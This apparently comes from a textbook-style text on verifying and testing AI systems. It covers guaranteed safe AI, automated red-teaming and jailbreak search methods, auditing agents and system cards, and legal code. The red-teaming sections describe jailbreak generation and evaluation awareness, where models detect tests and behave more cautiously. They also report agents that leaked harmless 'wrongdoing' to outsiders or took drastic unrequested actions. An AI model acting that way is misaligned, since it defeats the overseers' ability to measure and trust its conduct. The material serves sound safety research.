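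Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to things such as the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Csmith's tests of CompCert had shown a similar pattern.

The 16 bugs in the three research systems suggest where to test verified software, though they cannot show how often it fails in general. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the assumptions behind the proofs, and these tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A tester of the refund program might likewise concentrate on the code that reads amounts from the website and sends payments to the card company.

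### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers accept that every proof rests on a model and conclude that AI developers should build better models. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof or, for example, an upper limit on the probability of harm.

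The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

A verifier can check each of an AI system's outputs before it takes effect, without explaining how the system works. For instance, the shop could let its chatbot pay refunds only through the corrected refund program. The program then keeps r ≤ p whatever the chatbot or the customer writes, and the proof doesn't require a theory of language. This protects the shop's money, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from promising a second refund.

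Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. They cite two familiar problems: inputs in use may not resemble the test inputs, and attackers may search better than testers. They add that a system might behave differently because it detects signs of a test, and that an adversary may have planted a hidden trigger that is extremely hard to find. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models in engineering, but it is weaker support for guarantees against adversaries, because the wind and traffic a bridge must withstand are not chosen to exploit mistakes in the engineer's calculations.

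Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their results. Black-box fuzzing, which they describe as a form of automated red-teaming, is level 4, and fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states is level 5. A proven limit on the probability of failure is level 9. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

A separate scale ranks world models from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret, and level 4 is a model that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The two scales have to be used together, because a perfect proof about an unreliable simulator would still include the simulator's mistakes.

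### Modelling what nobody can predict

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The uncertainty is Bayesian if the modeller can assign probabilities, for example that 2% of refund requests are fraudulent, and Knightian if the modeller doesn't know them. With Knightian uncertainty, the model allows a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one.

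The refund proof already treats customers this way. It allows any request, of any size, at any time, so the engineer doesn't need to know why customers ask for money. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a cautious model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that could happen, as the abstract models used in model checking do. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact.

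A model must allow enough behavior to be sound, but not so much that nothing can be proved. Suppose the shop models its help desk by assuming that employees might do anything. This model is sound, but it allows an employee to pay out 120 on an order of 100, so the engineer can't prove that the shop never overpays. The proof works if the shop assumes that employees pay refunds only through the program, but that assumption depends on how employees behave, and a persuasive caller may get one to pay a refund some other way.

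Critics have focused on this point. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another comment asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, since the approach is meant for AI systems that could manipulate people. The claims in Ammann's post are too narrow to require such a model. The post recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for the approach to make chatbots safe.

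Uncertainty about the model also limits the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, the probability that it is safe in the real world is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

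Engineers cannot get the value of ε from the proof. If they estimated it only by checking the model's predictions, then by the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error. They would also have to assume that those steps resemble the ones in use, the same assumption that Dalrymple and colleagues criticise in testing.

A runtime monitor can reduce reliance on the model by checking it during use. It compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree. This is useful even with a proof, because the proof holds only while the model is accurate. The reader who found the models "risible" thought monitoring an excellent idea, but overlooked this dependence in calling it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. A monitor helps only if it detects the error in time and a safe alternative exists. Dalrymple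 and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe.

Ammann describes a design that relies heavily on this backup. Engineers have to prove only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in states from which the backup can recover. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. This replaces a long prediction with many short ones, but the engineers still need to know which states the backup can recover from.

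### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world will not be available in the near future. His main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep running despite a defective transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

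Ammann answers that a proof can also establish a limit, for example that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, given the model, so certainty and a rough estimate are not the only options. This is a fair correction if Dickson takes the programme to promise a failure rate of zero, but it helps less with the most dangerous uses. Dickson points out that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be much less interesting than a guarantee against it.

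The dispute is clearest over DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, estimates that simulating the virus and body would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

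Ammann proposes an easier check. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone, so a verifier could test each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious model. But it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, which is using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA. Ammann acknowledges that the full proposal is too hard for current technology.

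Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's post complained that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal. If the pathogens are listed as exact sequences, an engineer can specify precisely how the machine checks each order against the list. The proof would not show that the list is complete.

Dickson raises a similar objection about measurement. Physical predictions need data about a system's starting state, which can be very hard to collect. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about a million times as much. Ammann replies that a cautious model needs only limits on the starting values. This works for the temperature of a machine, but it is much less clear what the limits would be for a brain, or which of them would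 rule out manipulation.

Even a correct proof helps only if it describes the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a synthesis machine's wiring matches the design in the proof, or that an online chatbot is the one its certificate describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. The buyer then has less to check but has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

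Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that any plan for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reason to build such models, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. The second is that if a dangerous AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every plan that could cause harm.

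### A claimed mathematical limit

Dickson's objections are practical and might weaken as science improves. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims there is also a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no much shorter program can print them.

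Hasan encodes an input, an AI system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. Hasan proves that, for all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

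To see why, suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 10,000. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one of such a statement, then prints the x in that statement. The program needs a fixed part, say 5,000 bits, plus about 14 bits to write the number 10,000. It would print x using only about 5,014 bits, so the statement that this takes more than 10,000 bits would be false. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't prove it.

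This argument is correct, but it hardly involves the policy. It is Chaitin's 1974 theorem, which says that a formal theory cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than a certain limit. Adding P(x) to the statement does not change the proof.

Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a case complies without proving anything about its complexity. For example, a record might list a million orders, each with a price of 100 and a single refund chosen at random from 1 to 100. The record almost certainly has a complexity of millions of bits. A verifier can still confirm that every refund is within the price by making a million comparisons, and that calculation can be written as a proof in any theory that includes basic arithmetic. The proof doesn't require showing that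 the record is complex, which the theory may be unable to do.

The conclusion fails in this way whenever a computer can check compliance in a finite number of steps. One of Hasan's examples is a minimum stopping distance, which a computer can check if the policy defines it exactly and the record contains the measurements. Hasan's remedy, which is to attach to each output a proof that it complies, has the same problem. If the theory could not prove compliance for some outputs, nobody could attach such a proof to them within that theory.

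Rice's theorem shows that there are real limits of this kind for properties that cover everything a program might ever do. Any fixed theory that proves only true statements will fail to prove some safe programs safe. Even a short program can be one of these, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the theory's axioms and overpays a refund if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program never overpays, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a theory of the usual strength cannot prove this.

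### Progress by 2026

The largest practical test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple directed it before Ammann took over. According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

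The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI to software tools for modelling and proof.

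The programme also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators use it. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

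The first change partly supports Dickson. He expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and language models have since become much better at proofs. Ammann likewise expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Ammann's thesis includes plans for tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions, but these are described as aims, so the thesis is not yet evidence that the tools work.

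Cybersecurity is also where exact models are easiest to build, because the proofs are about programs. The thesis cites an earlier American project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The programme's theoretical work aims further, at a common language for models whose states need not be finite in number or separate from one another, and which can therefore include continuous quantities such as voltage and temperature. Such a state space can be well defined even though nobody could list its states.

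The programme now combines formal verification with adversarial testing. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to evaluate those components as adversaries. ARIA was accepting further proposals until 31 October and planned to notify applicants by 30 November.

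## Red-teaming language models

No proof covers everything the shop's chatbot might write to a customer, so the shop has to test the chatbot by attacking it. Companies that develop language models also hire people to attack their models, much as organisations hire teams to test their staff. They use other language models too, which can write far more attacks than people can.

### Human and automatic attackers

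*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which 324 paid online workers attacked Anthropic's models 38,961 times. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it produce something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that scores replies for harm, which gave them an automatic oracle.

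The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They asked three other people to rate the success of 1,000 of the attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement among these raters and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

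The attacks were also less varied than readers might expect from their number. About 50 workers wrote 80% of them, and some reused one template with different words because they were paid by the task. None of the workers asked the models for harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. The researchers also found a successful kind of attack that none of the workers had tried.

One safety method generated 16 replies and showed only the least harmful. Models using this method were the hardest to attack, but the researchers thought this was partly because their replies were evasive. A refund chatbot that refused every customer would never overpay, so a test for overpayment should be paired with a test of whether the chatbot approves the refunds it should.

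In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced human attackers with a language model, which wrote half a million questions for a chatbot developed by DeepMind. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures to study.

People tended to provoke the chatbot, while the attacking model also found harmless questions that got offensive replies. In an earlier collection of questions from paid human adversaries, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions written by the attacking model.

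### Why the search needs novelty

Perez and colleagues then used the results to guide the search. In the usual loop, a generator writes a message or a whole conversation, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The judge can be a classifier or a language model with written instructions. The score changes what the generator writes next, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains it to produce high-scoring outputs more often. A random sample of requests, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare behaviours, doesn't have this feedback.

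With this training, the generator got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions. But 78% of those questions contained the same word, because the generator had found one pattern that worked and kept using it.

Suppose one way of asking the refund chatbot for a second refund gets an average score of 0.9 from the judge, and another gets 0.8. A generator rewarded only for its average score does best if it uses the first way every time, since using each half the time gives 0.85. Training also makes the generator more likely to repeat its first success, so it may stop trying other requests before it learns whether they work. The shop would then get thousands of examples of one weakness without learning about the other.

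Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore reward novelty as well. In simplified form, the generator tries to maximise the average of

R(y) + λN(x),

where x is the request, y is the target's reply, R(y) is the judge's score, and N(x) is higher the less x resembles earlier requests. The number λ sets how much novelty counts.

Let N be 1 for a request unlike any before it and 0 for a repeat, and let λ be 0.5. Repeating the first request now earns 0.9, while trying the second for the first time earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A new request that achieves nothing earns 0.5, so requests that work still earn more. If λ were 1, a useless new request would earn 1.0, more than a repeated success, and the generator could earn high rewards without finding any failures.

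The full formula has two more terms. One penalises text that departs too far from ordinary language, which keeps the generator from producing gibberish, and the other rewards randomness. Hong and colleagues found that randomness alone added little, because a generator can choose at random among a few requests it has already tried.

They measured novelty by comparing sequences of words and lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each sentence. When the target had to continue a text, their generator got about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but from much more varied requests. When the target had to follow instructions, the generator's requests were again more varied, and they also got more toxic replies. The generator also got toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained extensively to avoid them.

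The novelty term N(x) works like a fuzzer's rule of keeping inputs that reach new code, but it is calculated from the request alone, whereas code coverage records what the program did. Two requests with different wording may trigger the same weakness in the refund chatbot, and changing one word in a request may trigger a different weakness.

### A grid in place of code coverage

A tester can also decide in advance which kinds of attack to search for. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten types of risk along one side, such as violence or fraud, and ten styles of attack along the other, such as role play or a false claim of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. Researchers call this a quality-diversity archive because it keeps the best example of each kind instead of the best examples overall.

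In each round, the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks a second cell to improve. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the second cell's risk and style, and the target answers it. A judge then compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the second cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

The judge compares two answers instead of scoring one because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one cannot score higher. Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one risk often works for another after small changes. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues had it rewrite each prompt only within its own cell.

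After 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, a separate judge rated the answers to about 92% of the stored prompts as unsafe. For two other models the figure was 98%. These percentages describe the best prompts from a long search, so they show how many kinds of attack can succeed but not how often an ordinary harmful request does.

The search uses the grid to choose where to look next, as a fuzzer uses a coverage map. But people choose the grid's rows and columns, whereas a compiler finds a program's edges in the program. Samvelyan and colleagues built their list of risks by expanding an existing one. A shop testing its chatbot might use double refunds, late refunds and refunds on other people's orders as its rows. It could fill every cell and still miss that the chatbot gives away vouchers, because no row covers vouchers.

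Ganguli and colleagues found signs of this problem when reviewers sorted a sample of attacks into 20 topics and often chose "Other". A later method, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell. It collected 10,418 different prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the original method. The larger collection gives developers more examples to learn from, but it does not add categories the designers left out.

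### Auditing agents

Recent tools test what a model does over a whole task. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free program in which one language model, the auditor, tests a target model. A researcher gives the auditor a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target deceives a client. The auditor then invents a situation, plays the user, and makes up both the tools, such as an email account, and the results the target gets from using them. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, including deception of users and self-preservation.

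Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. It used each of five models as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. In these tests, models acting as agents in fictional organisations sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when it was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea.

Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. It also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the instructions are likely to provoke the behaviour. They are more useful for comparing models given the same tests.

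A low score may also mean that the auditor is weak. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces a rival tool and compares it with Petri on Claude Haiku 4.5. On the paper's measure of harm, Petri's conversations scored 13.0 and ANCHOR's scored 82.1. Giving Petri ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model did not help. The comparison changes several things at once, because ANCHOR uses a specially trained auditor and real coding agents whose actions take effect, while Petri simulates the results. It still shows that the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how it is audited.

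Testers can measure an auditor by planting faults, as they do with fuzzers. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of models with hidden behaviours for auditing agents to discover. In one set-up, Petri holds about 318 conversations with a model, and a judge picks the 50 most worrying or bizarre for the agent to read. If the judge overlooks a revealing conversation, the agent never sees it.

### Competitions and system cards

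Companies also invite outsiders to attack their models. OpenAI offered selected researchers a bounty for finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, according to *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's blog review of the model's safety report. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. Such contests matter because attackers adapt, and published defences that withstood a fixed set of known attacks have often failed once testers designed attacks specifically against them.

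Public events bring in many more people but give them less time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises, including one at the hacker conference DEF CON. It reports that crowds with a time limit mostly tested risks that were easy to trigger, so harder ones may have gone untested.

Developers publish red-teaming results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mixed results. The model did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity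 jailbreak, though that result depends on how hard its testers searched.

System cards sometimes record what earlier checks missed. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a better detector had found three more cases in which the model solved a test problem in an unintended way. Correcting for these cases lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on typical user traffic, the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI thought detection errors might explain the increase. Mowshowitz replied that a developer has to assume the worst until it has investigated such errors. He also doubted that the tests in the system card would have caught a new kind of problem.

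### How often the judges are right

Judges usually work from a written scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a clear refusal scores 1, a refusal that still gives some help scores 2 to 4, meaningful partial help scores 5 to 7, and concrete help scores 8 to 10. For the refund chatbot, a plain no to a second refund would score 1 and a firm promise would score 10. "I'll ask a colleague to arrange something" is harder to score, because it might be a polite refusal or a commitment.

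Samvelyan and colleagues checked their judges on 100 prompts and replies. People agreed with each other on 83% of them, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 81%. Such high agreement can be misleading when failures are rare, because most of the replies a judge flags may be harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are failures and a judge is right about 90% of both the failures and the harmless replies. It will flag 9 failures and 99 harmless replies, so only about 8% of the flagged replies will be failures.

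*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a method that treats the safety claims in a system card as a specification and looks for counterexamples. A manual check found 56 such claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested by sending the model prompts, because most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

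The researchers chose 97 test prompts on self-harm, violence and discrimination from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. These prompts tested only 17 of the 29 claims. Even when a claim and a prompt are both about violence, the model's answer to the prompt may not be evidence for or against the claim.

Refusal is also not always the right behaviour to look for. If a card states that a model occasionally helps with serious misuse, an example of such help confirms the claim. The researchers judged that a change from refusal to compliance would contradict 11 of the claims, and the benchmark covered nine of these.

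LEST then reworded the 97 requests automatically, for example by replacing a word, adding an adjective or paraphrasing the sentence. Filters removed versions that were ungrammatical or too different in meaning from the original, leaving 1,836. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three automatic judges voted on the replies to the new versions and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the rewording.

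Three researchers examined every flagged case. They confirmed a failure only if the new request kept the harmful intent of the original and the reply really gave the help requested.

| Check | Yes | No | Unclear | No consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new request keep the harmful intent? | 88 | 159 | 47 | 18 | 312 |
| Does the reply really comply? (Checked only after "yes" or "unclear" above) | 19 | 94 | 13 | 9 | 135 |

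Only 19 cases, or 6%, passed both checks. The other 94% can't all be counted as the judges' errors, because in 159 cases the rewording had made the request harmless. The model may have been right to answer those requests, and the judges right to say that it had. The judges' errors are clearer in the second row, where people found no real compliance in 94 of the 135 replies.

The rewording looked much more reliable before the models answered, with 89% of a sample of 150 new requests keeping their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. The flagged share is lower because a model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. If 11% of the 1,836 requests lost their harmful intent and each went to two models, there were about 400 chances for a false alarm, more than enough to produce the 159.

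The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims, though some of these contradictions depend on how one reads the card. One claim came from Anthropic's report of Claude's results on a particular set of questions about bias. Moshood and colleagues read part of it as a claim about the model's general behaviour, and counted a reply to a very different request against it. The researchers' agreement on which claims a refusal test could contradict was only 0.46.

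The study also provides little evidence about failures that the judges missed, because people checked only flagged cases. The judges left unflagged about 3,100 replies to reworded versions of requests that the models had refused. If 1% of these replies were real failures, the judges missed about 31, more than the study confirmed. Unlike an attacker, the method did not adapt its requests to the models' answers, and it covered only two models and three subjects. For the three claims without a counterexample, the researchers report only that they observed none.

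### What counts as the same request

Rewording a request is a metamorphic test, like splitting a refund in two. The tester expects the same outcome when only the wording changes, so they need to know whether two wordings express the same request.

Suppose a customer has already been refunded 60 on an order of 100 and asks for "the other 60". The chatbot should refuse, since only 40 is left. A rewording tool might turn this request into "Can I have 60 for the trouble this order has caused me?" The sum is the same, but this is a request for compensation, which the shop sometimes pays. If the chatbot agrees, it may have been tricked, or it may have applied the compensation policy correctly. Which of these happened depends on whether the order caused any trouble, and that cannot be determined by measuring how similar the two sentences are.

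The chatbot's reply can be just as hard to classify. It might refuse the refund but offer a "goodwill credit" of 60 towards the next order. The refund total r stays at 60, so the assertion r ≤ p holds, but the customer has received 120 in money and credit for an order of 100.

The shop could count every credit as a refund, but that would forbid a voucher of 5 for a customer who has had a full refund and also waited three weeks for a parcel. The manager may want to allow that voucher. Counting a credit only when it replaces a refund would permit it, but the judge would have to work out why the chatbot offered the credit. The chatbot could describe the same credit of 60 as an apology in one conversation and as a substitute for a refund in another.

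A limit on the total value of refunds and credits would be easy to check and would protect the shop's money, but it would block some payments that a manager would approve and allow others that a manager would refuse.

### Models that detect a test

Even a perfect judge can assess only how a model behaves during tests. Many capable models can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and then behave more cautiously. This breaks one of the assumptions needed to estimate a failure rate, that test inputs come from the same mix as inputs in real use.

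Suppose a chatbot completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 300 show how it treats customers. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 1% instead of 0.1%. In practice, the tester does not know what percentage the model recognised, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that shows it.

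Anthropic tried to make the tests more realistic in *Petri 2.0* (2026). It rewrote the instructions with more background detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise any message that looks implausible. It then counted how often models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test. For Claude models, both changes together lowered this rate by a median of 47%, compared with 22% for the new instructions alone and 37% for the classifier alone. These are relative reductions, so a 47% reduction would take a model from mentioning the test in 20% of conversations to about 11%.

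Some clues that a scenario is a test are easy to remove, such as inconsistent results from a tool. Others are part of what is being tested. For example, to find out whether a model misuses unusual authority, the auditor has to give it that authority, which may itself look suspicious.

Greater realism can also hide failures. In the revised tests, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading the transcripts, the developers thought this was probably because they had made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and some models had missed them, rather than because the models' behaviour had improved.

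Most of the misbehaviour scores hardly changed in these tests, which suggests that awareness of being tested had a limited effect on them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports a more direct experiment, in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in that model. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, but most other results changed little. Anthropic's ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look slightly safer than it was.

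Tests can also start from real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits in which an auditor continues the public record of a real coding session for several turns. Because the session's history is real, the auditor only has to invent what comes next. Anthropic has also released an addition to Petri that tests a model with its real instructions and the real software around it.

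### Attempts at a standard

Results are hard to compare when teams use different attackers, judges and levels of realism. Feffer and colleagues complained more broadly in 2024 that "red-teaming" had no clear meaning. A 2023 US executive order had mentioned the term eight times and told agencies to develop guidelines, but it did not specify which risks a team should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings.

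The six exercises Feffer and colleagues studied differed on all of these points. Some teams looked for risks to national security, others for anything "harmful". Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found. The researchers accept that red-teaming can be useful, but argue that offering it as an answer to every concern about AI comes close to "security theater".

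They propose questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, covering the model version, the threat model, the measure of success, the team's skills and resources, and who will see the report. For the refund chatbot, the answers would include whether a goodwill credit counts as a failure and how many conversations a person read.

Others have tried to define red-teaming. *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which is roughly a structured search for harmful capabilities and outputs and for threats to infrastructure, but still treats red-teaming as an umbrella term for many methods. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) classifies the kinds of attack and separates red-teaming from ordinary tests of bias and trustworthiness. These papers make it easier to describe what a team did,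 but two teams using the same definition can put very different amounts of effort into the search.

Shared tools address more of the complaint, because another team can run the same instructions on the same model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will see the tool's results as neutral. But Anthropic describes the original instructions and scales as examples that users should adapt, so two results from Petri may come from different tests. Mowshowitz would like every developer to run every test that any one of them runs, which would at least let readers compare system cards.

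## Searching for loopholes in laws translated into code

Tax and benefit laws describe how to calculate who pays or receives how much, and governments already run programs that apply them. Once someone has translated such a law into code, a search program can look for loopholes, which are courses of action that comply with the law's wording but defeat its purpose.

The translation turns the law into a transition system. The facts of a case are the state, the legal acts people can perform are the actions, and the conditions in the statute are guards, which a state must satisfy before an action can have its legal effect. The table of refund rules already had this form, with d ≤ 30 as one of its guards.

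Section 1(3) of the British Nationality Act 1981 fits the same pattern. It covers children born in the United Kingdom who are not citizens at birth. Such a child has a right to be registered as a citizen if a parent becomes a citizen or settles in the country while the child is a minor, and if someone applies during that time. The state consists of the child's place of birth, age and citizenship and the parents' status. The parent's settling and the application are actions. The guard fails if the parent settles only after the child has come of age.

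### The British Nationality Act as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the act into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. The rule for section 1(1), simplified, is that a person becomes a British citizen on their date of birth if they were born in the UK, the act was in force by that date, and at least one parent was a citizen or settled in the UK on that date. To answer a question about a particular person, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts.

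The program answered questions about individuals and did not search for loopholes, but writing it exposed decisions the act had left open. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as if it had been born there to a qualifying parent, so the baby should be a citizen from birth. The date of birth may be unknown, so Sergot and colleagues used the date the baby was found. They also had to rewrite every rule that mentioned a parent so that the program recorded who was a parent on which date. This was necessary because a later section of the act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry.

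Some conditions, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", were too vague to code. The program assumed people met them and gave answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected and could usually tell which reading Parliament had intended. They had deliberately picked a fairly self-contained act that no court had yet interpreted, so older laws may be harder.

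### Catala

Statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps this order. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000, another raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third withdraws the exemption from anyone who has used it in the past two years. In Catala, each paragraph of the law appears next to its code, and the programmer marks which pieces of code are exceptions to which. If two conflicting exceptions apply to the same case, the program reports an error and shows where both come from.

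Catala measures durations in days, so the programmer has to decide how many days to count as "two years". Two years contain 730 days, or 731 if they include 29 February. A limit of 730 lets some sellers qualify a day before the second anniversary of moving in, while a limit of 731 makes others wait until a day after it.

Merigoux and colleagues also coded the 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders that define French family benefits. Their program gave the same results as the official online calculator on a set of test cases. They found an error in the calculator only when they read its source code, which is part of a project called OpenFisca. The calculator applied the income limit to families with one child in overseas territories, although the law exempts them. The mistake was in the software and did not come from a loophole or an ambiguity in the law, and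 OpenFisca's developers then corrected it.

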